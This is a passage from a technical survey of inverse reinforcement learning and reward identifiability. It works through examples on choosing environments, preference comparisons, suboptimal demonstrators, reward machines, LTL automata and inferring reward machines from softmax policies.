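It is therefore better to look for very different environments than to collect many similar ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same measure to choose environments. It notes, however, that when two environments are similar, a reward learnt in one is guaranteed to work in the other.

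### Choosing environments for an exactly optimal agent

An exactly optimal agent shows which action is better but not by how much, so each environment gives the observer only inequalities on the reward. Amin and Singh address this by choosing the environments one after another, so that the agent's behavior in each gives useful information about the reward. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer can set any transitions.

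Their method begins by finding the best state. The observer divides the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

The observer then changes the best and worst states so that an agent that enters one never leaves. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent in some state C takes the gamble at α = 0.5, the reward in C is at most halfway between the worst and the best. The observer then raises α to 0.75 for that state and keeps halving the range of possible rewards. Every state has its own α, so the observer can test them all in one environment.

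For d states, this method takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments to find every reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. With 256 states, it takes eight environments to find the best state, eight to find the worst, and six more to find the other rewards to within 0.01. The observer recovers any non-constant reward up to scale and an added constant. With only two environments, two softmax agents can reveal more, including the reward's scale relative to a known temperature and rewards that depend on the action, but only if the softmax model is correct.

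Most experimenters can't set transitions however they like, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer with a limited list of environments, such as a psychologist who can move the walls of a mouse's maze. In their example, a mouse always takes the shortest path to square x. It may also get a small reward at square y, but the psychologist can't tell from its path as long as y is on a shortest path to x. After the psychologist moves the walls, the mouse goes to y instead whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. This behavior limits the possible ratios between the two rewards.

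For such cases, they propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of consistent rewards. Later environments tend to remove less, because some of the rewards they rule out have already been removed by earlier ones. From this, they prove that the greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan to do nearly as well. Computing the rule exactly is usually impractical, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

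They tested repeated experiments on 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze and Ng and Russell's heuristic, the largest error in any square was above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes. That is more than half the highest reward, and far too large to identify the five squares worth 1.

### Learning from mistakes on a series of tasks

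Changing the transitions is often harder than giving the agent extra reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a fixed part specific to the person and a known part specific to the task. When someone parks a car, for example, the task reward is for getting into the space, and the fixed part covers things like not boxing in the neighbours.

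Suppose an observer of the agent in the two rooms knows only that B's reward exceeds A's by between 0 and 3. The observer offers an extra reward of 1.5 for each step in A, and the agent goes to A. When the offer drops to 0.75, the agent returns to B, and when it rises to 1.125, the agent goes to A again. The difference must therefore be between 0.75 and 1.125, and further offers would narrow this range towards the true value of 1. Because the extra reward is in known units, the observer also learns the scale of the agent's reward, which can't be learned by changing the transitions when the agent is exactly optimal. Amin and colleagues show that the observer can test every state at once this way, so the number of tasks grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states.

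If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer can't guarantee finding the reward, because the same task might come up every day. But in that case, an assistant that has to act for the person can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count the assistant's mistakes. The assistant proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal is a mistake, meaning that it falls short by more than ε.

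Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts as if the reward at its centre were correct. After a mistake, the person's demonstration rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. In d dimensions, each cut multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). Rewards within ε/2 of the true one always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

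2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

where every reward is between −1 and 1 and d is one less than the number of states. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 24 mistakes for two rooms and about 1.1 million for 256 states. The second figure is too large to be of practical use. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes on the order of d log(1/ε) in the worst case, so the limit could only fall by roughly a factor of d. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, which can be much smaller.

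A person is more likely to show one trajectory than an entire policy. Amin and colleagues have the person start that trajectory in the state where the assistant made its mistake, because a trajectory from the usual starting state might never reach it. A single trajectory is also noisy, so the algorithm collects a batch of corrections before it cuts down the set of possible reward functions.

### Comparing trajectories

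Instead of demonstrating, a person can look at two trajectories and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues work out what such comparisons reveal if the observer has unlimited data in one environment. In the noisy version, the person prefers a trajectory with total reward G₁ to one with total G₂ with probability

exp(βG₁)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β is known. A larger β means fewer errors.

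These comparisons can distinguish the agent that likes B from the one that likes certain buttons if the trajectories start in different rooms. For example, suppose one trajectory stays in A forever, and another starts in B, leaves at once and then stays in A. Under the reward of the agent that likes B, their totals are 0 and 2.77, so a person who judges by that reward with β = 1 picks the second trajectory 94 per cent of the time. Under the other agent's reward, both totals are −3.22, so the person picks each trajectory half the time. If every trajectory starts in A, no comparison can distinguish the two rewards, because they differ by potential shaping, which changes the total of every trajectory from A by the same amount.

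The table gives the results for each kind of comparison. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory, and "matched shaping" means potential shaping where the potential has the same value in every starting state.

| What the person compares | What the comparisons leave open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories, with noise (Theorem 3.9) | Matched shaping; rewards for unreachable transitions |
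| Fragments, without noise (Theorem 3.10) | Rewards for impossible transitions and the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in order |
| Whole trajectories, without noise (Theorem 3.11) | Matched shaping, the scale and rewards for unreachable transitions, and possibly more |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without noise (Theorem 3.12) | Matched shaping, the scale and rewards for unreachable transitions |

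Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal even the added constant, because one of the fragments can be empty. With β = 1, a person prefers a single step with a reward of 1 to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, and the observer can calculate the reward from that percentage.

An error-free ranking contains much less information about the reward than noisy comparisons do. Suppose a third room, C, is better than B, and the rewards in A and B are 0 and 1. A person who never makes errors will always prefer a step in C to a step in B, whether C's reward is 1.5 or 3. A noisy person will prefer it 62 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. The size of the gap also affects an error-free person's choices when outcomes are uncertain. A coin toss between A and C is worth less than B if C's reward is 1.5 and more if it is 3. Asking an error-free person about lotteries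 therefore reveals as much as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, except for the reward's scale. Amin and Singh use gambles for this reason.

The advantage of noise depends on the exact formula for the errors and on asking about each pair many times. Real people may make errors for reasons such as boredom, which have little to do with how close two trajectories are. The percentages would then reflect their attention rather than their preferences.

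Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone when each rules out rewards that the other allows. For instance, a softmax policy with a known temperature fixes the reward's scale but allows any shaping. Adding choices between lotteries, which leave the scale open when used alone, restricts the shaping to matched shaping. The combination therefore fixes the scale and allows only matched shaping, unless the reward is equivalent to zero. If the agent in the two rooms can start in either room, matched shaping only adds a constant.

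However, many sources share the same gaps if they all come from one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to learn a reward that works in others. Its example uses two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Every reward consistent with feedback from the first grid is also consistent with feedback from the second, but not the other way round. A reward learnt in the first grid therefore works in both, while one learnt in the second can fail in the first.

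### Demonstrators who fall short

Racing teams have recordings of junior drivers as well as professionals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows how the junior drivers' recordings can narrow the set of reward functions consistent with an exactly optimal policy. The observer needs to know an upper limit ξ on how much value the weaker driver loses, from any starting state, compared with the optimal one.

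In the explicit formula for consistent rewards, an action that the optimal agent doesn't take can have a Q-value below the best by any gap g(s, a) ≥ 0. A weaker agent loses this gap each time it takes the action. Its total loss is the sum of these losses, weighted by how often it incurs them and discounted over time, and can't exceed ξ.

Suppose a weaker agent in the two rooms always moves. It loses the gap g(B, move) each time it is in B, which is every second step. Starting from B, its total discounted loss is g(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …), or 4g/3. If the observer knows that this loss is at most 1, the gap is at most 0.75. A penalty of 3 for leaving B would make the gap 3.5, so the observer can rule it out, which an optimal agent's behaviour wouldn't allow.

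The weaker agent only helps if it takes actions that the optimal one avoids and the limit on its loss is small. Even then, it can't reduce the ambiguity caused by shaping, because shaping doesn't change any gap. For example, the strange reward table in which both actions gave more reward in A than in B has the same gaps of 0.5 as the true reward, so no weaker agent could rule it out. This approach also needs extra data, especially when the weaker agent rarely takes the actions of interest.

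In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do without an optimal agent. The observer specifies a limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Each limit is a linear constraint, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator has a small enough limit and spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator has covered.

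The set can approach what an optimal demonstrator would have revealed even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This happens if, for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would lose more under it than their limit allows. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

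They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learnt to call five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew one tool. The recovered reward model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

These results also depend on how the method picks one reward from the set. A constant reward respects every limit, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they believe to be much worse. A limit that is too strict can also exclude the true reward. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

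### Whether the reward is really the same

All these methods assume that the reward stays the same across environments, agents and kinds of data, apart from any task reward that the observer knows.

Two softmax policies provide a partial check on whether two agents share a reward. In the two rooms, agents with different discount factors give the observer four action probabilities, while a reward has only three unknowns apart from the added constant. If the agents share a reward and temperature, the log odds of moving from A plus the log odds of moving from B must be the same for both, because the differences in value cancel over a round trip. Suppose one agent moves from A 80 per cent of the time and from B 20 per cent, while the other moves from A 67 per cent of the time and from B 20 per cent. Their sums differ, so they can't have the same reward and temperature.

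But agents with different rewards can pass this check. If the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 only likes certain buttons and the one with a discount factor of 0.25 likes being in B, they choose B 80 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. Two agents that both like being in B would also choose it at these rates. So would two agents that both like certain buttons, if the less patient one also had twice the temperature. In all three cases, the observer would conclude that both agents like being in B.

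The assumption is most doubtful when the data come from different people. A junior racing driver may care more than a professional about not damaging the car, so some of what looks like lower skill may be a difference in aims. A person who compares trajectories may also have different preferences from the person who produced them. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person whose environment changes over time, as often happens in economics and finance. This avoids differences between people, but it requires that the person keep the same preferences throughout and have adapted fully to each change.

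## Checking that results on a product graph hold for the true objective

The rewards considered so far depend only on the agent's current state and action, but many tasks also depend on what happened earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that earns a reward for reaching an office only if it has already picked up coffee. A reward that depends only on the agent's position can't express this. The usual remedy is to add a small memory to the state, which makes the task an ordinary MDP, so all the earlier methods apply. Results about the enlarged MDP are useful only if they also hold for the original task.

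### A small product built by hand

A label is a short description of a state, such as "coffee" or "office". A reward machine is a finite automaton that starts at a known node. Each time the agent arrives in a state, the machine reads that state's label, outputs a reward that depends on its current node and the label, and moves to its next node. The product graph pairs every state of the environment with every node of the machine. Together with the machine's rewards, it forms the product MDP.

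Suppose the agent's task in the two-room example is to visit A and then be in B. Once it has been in A, it gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B. Each room's label is its name. The machine has two nodes, "before" and "after". It starts at "before", moves to "after" when it reads A, and stays there. It outputs a reward of 1 when it reads B at "after" and 0 otherwise. It also reads the starting room's label, but outputs no reward for it.

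An agent that starts in B can reach three of the four pairs:

| Room and node | "Stay" leads to | Reward | "Move" leads to | Reward | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, before | B, before | 0 | A, after | 0 | move | 1 |
| A, after | A, after | 0 | B, after | 1 | move | 2 |
| B, after | B, after | 1 | A, after | 0 | stay | 2 |

The fourth pair, room A at "before", never occurs, because arriving in A changes the node.

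The optimal agent leaves B the first time and stays there the second time. No policy that depends only on the current room can do this. The best such policy goes back and forth forever, and its value from B is 2/3, compared with 1 for the optimal agent. Randomising doesn't improve on it.

### Why a deterministic machine gives the right answer

A machine is deterministic if its current node and the label it reads determine its next node. The product then moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the machine moves from u to u′ when it reads the label of s′, and with probability zero otherwise.

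Each history of states and actions in the original environment corresponds to exactly one history in the product. The machine starts at a known node and each label determines its next move, so the original history fixes the machine's node at every step. Adding these nodes gives the product history, and deleting them recovers the original. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes this one-to-one match for state sequences and credits the underlying construction to Bacchus and colleagues (1996).

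Any policy for the original environment, even one that uses the whole history, therefore has a counterpart in the product that chooses the same actions after the same history. The two policies produce matching histories with equal probability, because the action and transition probabilities are the same. They also collect the same reward at each step, so their expected discounted returns are equal, which Toro Icarte and colleagues state as Observation 1.

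We still have to show that a policy using only the current pair can be optimal among all policies. Let V be the optimal value function of the product MDP. By the Bellman equation, the expected reward of any action plus γ times the expected V of the next pair is at most V of the current pair. When we add these inequalities along the agent's path, with the usual discounting, the intermediate values cancel. So no policy has an expected return above V of the starting pair, however much history it uses. If a policy takes a best action in every pair, each inequality becomes an equality, and the policy achieves this maximum. Its counterpart in the original environment is then optimal among all history-dependent policies.

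The same argument works for a softmax agent, because the entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities after each history. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that the optimal product policy under entropy regularisation is also unique, so each set of machine rewards determines one policy.

To follow an optimal product policy, the agent has to keep track of the machine's current node. The task must also require only finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a state. For example, a machine would need infinitely many nodes to give a bonus for entering B whenever that makes the two rooms' visit counts equal. Finally, the true objective must be the discounted sum of the machine's rewards, which is not the case for some tasks.

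### Automata that require a guess

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a designer can write requirements for an infinite run, such as "always avoid A" or "eventually settle in B". The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its run meets the requirement. To build a product, one translates the requirement into an automaton that reads the run's labels. A common type, the Büchi automaton, marks some transitions as accepting. It accepts a run that makes infinitely many accepting transitions.

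With a deterministic automaton, the product preserves probabilities as well as returns. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) notes that each run in the environment has exactly one counterpart in the product, so every policy has the same probability of success in both. But deterministic Büchi automata can't express some requirements, including "eventually settle in B". Nondeterministic ones can, because they allow several next nodes for the same label and accept a run if at least one sequence of choices works. In the product, the agent has to choose the next node each time it chooses an action.

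The right choice of automaton node may depend on future letters. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but only if the agent's choices of node correctly predict the next letter. If a fair coin decides the letters, the true probability of success is 1, but the probability in the product is 0 because no agent can keep predicting the flips correctly forever.

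*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives a milder example. The first label is a, and the later labels are either all a or all b. One outcome has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3. Both meet the requirement, so the true probability of success is again 1. But the agent has to pick a node that suits one outcome before it knows which will occur, so its highest probability of success in the product is 2/3.

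Such an error can change the policy. Suppose the agent had a second option that meets the requirement 70 per cent of the time and needs no guess. The optimal product policy would take it, even though the first option always meets the requirement. The product can only underestimate the probability of meeting the requirement, because every accepting run of the product meets it.

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of success in the product equals the highest probability of meeting the true requirement. A policy that is optimal in the product is then also optimal for the true requirement, because its probability of meeting that requirement is at least its probability of success in the product.

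Deterministic automata are good for MDPs, and so are limit-deterministic automata from the usual constructions. A limit-deterministic automaton leaves no choices once it has made an accepting transition. For "eventually settle in B", the automaton stays at its first node until the agent declares that it will stay in B from then on, which the agent can do at any time. The declaration moves the automaton to a second node, where every B it reads is an accepting transition and a single A means failure. Even if the MDP's transitions are random, the agent doesn't have to predict anything, because it can wait to declare this until it reaches states from which it can be sure of staying in B.

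Being limit-deterministic isn't enough. The automaton in the 2/3 example is also limit-deterministic, because the agent must make its only choice at the first step. The usual constructions work because they let the agent delay the choice.

Schewe and colleagues prove that a computer can check in exponential time whether an automaton is good for MDPs. They show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general test is unlikely. It is easier to start from a construction that is proven to produce automata with this property. Another option is to use a result from Hahn and colleagues, who show that an automaton is good for MDPs if it can match, move by move, another automaton that is good for MDPs and accepts the same runs.

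### Replacing the requirement with a discounted reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward, even when the true objective is to maximise the probability of meeting a requirement. One natural choice, a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, can favour the wrong policy. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare a policy that always makes an accepting transition every ten steps with a policy that makes one at every step in half of its runs and fails the requirement in the other half. If failed runs receive no reward, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, so the reward favours the riskier policy.

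Discounting causes a different error. Suppose an agent in A has only to reach B eventually, and it receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives. One button opens the door to B 10 per cent of the time, and the agent can keep trying. A second button takes it to B half the time and otherwise to a cell with no exit. An agent that keeps pressing the first button is certain to reach B eventually. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the expected discounted reward is 0.18 for this strategy and 0.5 for the second button. The first button has the higher discounted reward only if the discount factor is above 0.889. If it opened the door 1 per cent of the time, the discount factor would have to be above 0.990.

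A better reward machine would not solve this problem. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe a four-state environment in which the agent should eventually reach a goal. They prove that for every reward machine and discount factor, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the machine but not for reaching the goal. Discounted reward depends mostly on the first few steps, and the transition probabilities can make the right policy take longer than that to reach the goal.

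Hahn and colleagues avoid penalising slowness by choosing a number ζ just below 1 and adding a final state to the product. Every accepting transition leads to this state with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximises its chance of getting there. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) shows that this amounts to discounting by ζ only when the agent earns a reward. In the example with the door, an agent that keeps trying the first button now gets the full value of 1.

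A run that meets the requirement is certain to reach the final state, but a run that fails may also reach it if it makes some accepting transitions first. Among policies that use only the current pair, let f be the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term pattern, and let δ be the gap in success probability between the best policy and the best suboptimal one. For any such policy, the chance of reaching the final state exceeds the true probability of success by at most (1 − ζ)f, so the method picks an optimal policy whenever (1 − ζ)f < δ.

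Both f and δ depend on the environment. Suppose one option meets the requirement 90 per cent of the time, while another makes 20 accepting transitions and then no more. The second option reaches the final state with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, so the agent correctly picks the first only if ζ is above 0.891. With 200 accepting transitions, ζ has to be above 0.989. An observer or designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't tell in advance how high ζ has to be.

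If the best policy is certain to succeed, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but a learning algorithm may still need a high value. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model where one action leads to many accepting transitions followed by failure, and the other leads to certain success. With a low ζ, Q-learning treated the two actions as equally good. Its estimate of the first action's success probability fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

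Setting the discount factor to exactly 1 is unsafe. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) discusses a related method with two discount factors, in which the value function equals the probability of success only in the limit as both factors approach 1. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) warns that if one of the factors equals 1, an algorithm may converge to the wrong values and choose a suboptimal policy. For example, in a state that leads only back to itself, with no reward and no discounting, the Bellman equation becomes V = V, which any number satisfies.

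Long-run average rewards are more promising if the reward has a memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* considers a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward has no memory, a car that never goes there has the same long-run average as one that goes once. With a reward machine, which gives the reward a memory, a translation that preserves optimal policies exists for every LTL requirement. But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a finite number of interactions unless a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run meets the requirement.

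Using the wrong stand-in also distorts an inferred reward. Suppose an observer sees the agent keep trying the door that opens 10 per cent of the time. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for arriving in B, this behaviour is optimal only if pressing the other button carries a penalty of at least 0.32. The observer would therefore infer a penalty, even though the agent's only objective is to reach B.

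### From the product back to the reward

In the inverse problem, the observer sees states and actions but not nodes. If the machine is known and deterministic, the observer can work out the node at every step and so turn a record of the agent's behaviour into a record of its product policy. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) defines nondeterministic reward machines, where the agent chooses the next node as part of its action. Those choices would remain hidden from the observer.

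Assume that the observer knows the machine's nodes and how it moves between them, but not its rewards. Learning the machine itself is a further problem. After any history, a softmax agent follows its product policy for the current state-node pair. Two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour in the original environment exactly when they produce the same policy in every reachable pair. This lets the observer apply the earlier identifiability results to the product. The conditions for doing so are the author's own working, not a published theorem.

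The conclusions cover only reachable pairs, so the observer should delete the others before running a test. For example, on the product for "visit A, then B", the rank test for state-only rewards requires rank 3 when all four pairs are included. The stacked matrix has rank 2, so the reward seems unidentifiable. The product fails the test only because no action leads to room A at "before". Once that pair is deleted, the test requires rank 2, and the product passes.

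The agent may also never receive some of the machine's rewards. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, note that several machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on label sequences that the environment doesn't permit. If a machine penalises the agent for entering a cellar, for instance, the agent's behaviour in a building without a cellar can't reveal that penalty.

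The labels and the machine also have to be correct. Suppose an observer who ignores history records 1,000 choices by the exactly optimal agent that visits A and then settles in B. The agent chooses "stay" 998 of the 999 times it is in B, so the observer would naturally conclude that it is rewarded for being in B. An agent with that reward would stay in B from the start and earn nothing under the true objective. A labelling function that gave both rooms the same label would cause a similar error, because the machine could never register the visit to A.

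*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the precise requirement on the machine, which is that two histories can share a product state only if they end in the same environment state and earn the same rewards under every continuation. A machine that separates more histories than necessary still allows the true reward but may add unknowns, while one that merges histories that don't meet this condition may rule out the true reward.

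Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a machine from demonstrations and then run maximum-entropy IRL on the product. Their method learnt four multi-stage tasks, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four locations in order, where two standard methods without a machine failed. But it relies on the assumption that the learnt machine is "perfect", meaning that every optimal policy for the product is optimal for the original task.

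Even with the right machine, an unrestricted product reward is highly ambiguous. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues allows any value function on the product, which leaves one free number for each reachable pair of state and machine node. The 256-cell grid with a four-node machine could have up to 1,024 free numbers, compared with 256 without the machine.

Most of this freedom disappears if the reward may depend only on the node and the label. A four-node machine with five labels then has only 20 reward values. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) imposes this restriction by writing the product reward as a weighted sum of features. If the agent has a known deadline, the polynomial-time test for rewards built from features can then check the freedom that remains.

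In the small product for "visit A, then B", the restriction leaves four rewards, and a softmax policy with no deadline fixes only two combinations of them. Adding a constant to all four leaves the policy unchanged. So does adding 1 for every step that the agent waits in B before visiting A, and 2 for its first arrival in A. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting forever then brings an extra 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, which is also what the agent gains by going to A at once. Observing a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25 would reveal this change, because waiting forever would bring that agent only an extra 1.33, while going to A at once would still bring 2.

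### A machine that switches at every step

Sometimes neither a second discount factor nor a deadline helps. For example, suppose room A has label p and room B has label q, and the agent can stay or move to the other room at every step. The machine has two nodes, 0 and 1, and switches between them at every step, whatever label it reads. There are four rewards, one for each label at each node.

The two rooms offer the same destinations, so the value of a pair depends only on its node. Write r(u, p) and r(u, q) for the rewards at node u, and V(u′) for the value at the other node. Then

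Q(u, go to p) = r(u, p) + γV(u′) and Q(u, go to q) = r(u, q) + γV(u′).

The future value is the same for both choices, so it cancels when we subtract. The policy at each node depends only on r(u, p) − r(u, q). At a temperature of 1, these two rewards give the same policy:

| Reward | p at node 0 | q at node 0 | p at node 1 | q at node 1 | Agent goes to p from node 0 | Agent goes to p from node 1 |
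|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 added at node 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

The agent can't avoid node 0 or visit it more often, so the extra 5 never affects its choices. The four reward numbers amount to a difference and an overall level at each of the two nodes, and the policy fixes only the differences. Raising both levels equally adds a constant, but raising only one changes how good the nodes are relative to each other.

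The aperiodicity test can mislead the observer if it is run on the environment alone. The environment is aperiodic because the agent can stay in a room. In the product, every step changes the node, so every cycle has an even length and the graph has period 2. Knowing the deadline doesn't help, since an agent with ten choices makes five at each node whatever it does. Observing agents with other discount factors, or in buildings with different transitions, doesn't help either. The node is an exogenous variable, like the weather in the earlier example.

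The level at each node would matter if the agent could leave the building, as in the earlier example with an exit. If leaving ends the episode and has value zero, it works as an anchor action. For a softmax agent with a temperature of 1, the value at each node is then V(u) = −log π(leave | u), and Theorem 1 gives all four rewards. If leaving actually has some other value that is the same at both nodes, all four inferred rewards are wrong by the same constant. If its value depends on the node, the error also distorts the comparison between the nodes.

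## Recovering a history-dependent reward from observed actions

An observer who knows a reward machine's nodes and transitions only has to find its rewards. More often, the observer doesn't know the machine and must infer from the agent's actions what the agent is keeping track of. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) addresses this problem for softmax agents. In its setting, the observer knows the environment and every state's label, and sees the agent's states and actions, but not the rewards or the machine's current node.

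### Behaviour that depends on past labels

Take the agent in the two-room example whose task is to visit A and then be in B. Suppose it starts in B and follows a softmax policy with a temperature of 1. Its action probabilities then depend on where it has been:

| Labels so far | Current room | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 40% | 60% |
| B, B | B | 40% | 60% |
| B, A | A | 27% | 73% |
| B, A, B | B | 73% | 27% |
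| B, A, A, B | B | 73% | 27% |

Shehab and colleagues call the complete version of this table a prefix tree policy. It gives the probability of each action for every state and every sequence of labels that can lead there, including the current state's label. The agent itself needs only the state and the machine's node. If the label history σ leads to node u, then

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u).

The observer knows the left-hand side for all histories up to some length, called the depth, but doesn't know which node any history leads to.

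Two reward machines are policy-equivalent with respect to a labelled environment if their optimal softmax policies give the same prefix tree policy. An observer who sees the agent act only in that environment cannot tell such machines apart. Machines that assign the same rewards to every label sequence are policy-equivalent, but so are many others. For example, adding 5 to both rewards at one node of the machine that switches at every step gives a policy-equivalent machine. Policy-equivalent machines can also have different numbers of nodes.

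### Turning differences in behaviour into a machine

In room B, the agent stays 40 per cent of the time after the history B and 73 per cent of the time after B, A, B. Its action probabilities depend only on the room and the node, so these two histories must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. Histories with equal action probabilities impose no constraint, because they could lead to the same node or to different nodes where the agent acts the same way.

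The algorithm collects all the negative examples up to the chosen depth and looks for the smallest machine that is consistent with them. It runs this search with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each possible transition has one such value, which is true if label k takes the machine from node i to node j. Every node must have exactly one transition for each label.

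Let B_k be the matrix of these values for label k, with a 1 in row i and column j if label k leads from node i to node j. The row vector (1, 0, …, 0) represents the starting node. Multiplying it by the matrices for a history's labels, in order, gives a vector with a single 1 at the node where the history ends. For each negative example, the two histories' vectors must have their 1s in different places. The algorithm tries one node, then two, and so on until the solver finds a machine.

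In the two-room example, one node fails as soon as the histories include B, A, B. Two nodes allow 16 possible sets of transitions, and the negative examples up to depth 3 rule out all but two of them. One is the true machine. The other goes back to "before" if the agent spends a second step in A, so it puts the history B, A, A, B at the same node as B. At depth 4 the observer sees that the agent behaves differently after these two histories, which leaves only the true machine. (An exactly optimal agent never spends a second step in A, so recordings of one couldn't settle this.)

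In the last step, the observer forms the product with the recovered machine, fills in the action probabilities, and uses the earlier linear-algebra method to find rewards that depend only on the node and the label. The steps before this one use neither the transition probabilities nor the assumption that the agent is optimal. They would find the nodes just as well if the agent were following a habit or a badly planned routine, provided its action probabilities depended only on the state and the node. A wrong assumption about optimality therefore distorts the rewards but not the machine's transitions.

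### How long the histories have to be

An agent might change its behaviour only after a very long history, so the observer needs to know when to stop looking. Shehab and colleagues prove that a depth of

|S| × u_max²

is always enough, where |S| is the number of states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes in the true machine. For the two rooms and a limit of two nodes this is 8, twice the depth that the example needed.

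To prove this, suppose that a recovered machine satisfies every negative example up to this depth but violates a longer one. Then two histories end in the same state and lead to the same node of the recovered machine, although the agent behaves differently after them. At each step of either history, the environment's state, the true machine's node and the recovered machine's node form a triple. There are at most |S| × u_max² such triples, so a history longer than this must repeat one. Removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that is still possible and ends in the same triple. Repeating this brings both histories within the limit.

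The shortened histories lead to the same nodes of the true machine as before, so the agent still behaves differently after them. They also still lead to a single node of the recovered machine. They therefore form a negative example within the original depth, and the recovered machine breaks it, which contradicts the assumption that it breaks none.

The proof holds only if the limit on the number of nodes is correct. An observer who wrongly assumed that one node was enough for the two-room task would calculate a sufficient depth of 2. The agent's behaviour shows no differences at that depth, so a one-node machine would fit perfectly and the observer would not detect the mistake. Setting the limit too high is safer, but the required depth grows with the square of the limit, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the depth.

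In practice the observer can often stop much earlier. Once all the machines within the node limit that fit the data are policy-equivalent, the observer can choose any of them, because the true machine is among them.

### Four tasks with known machines

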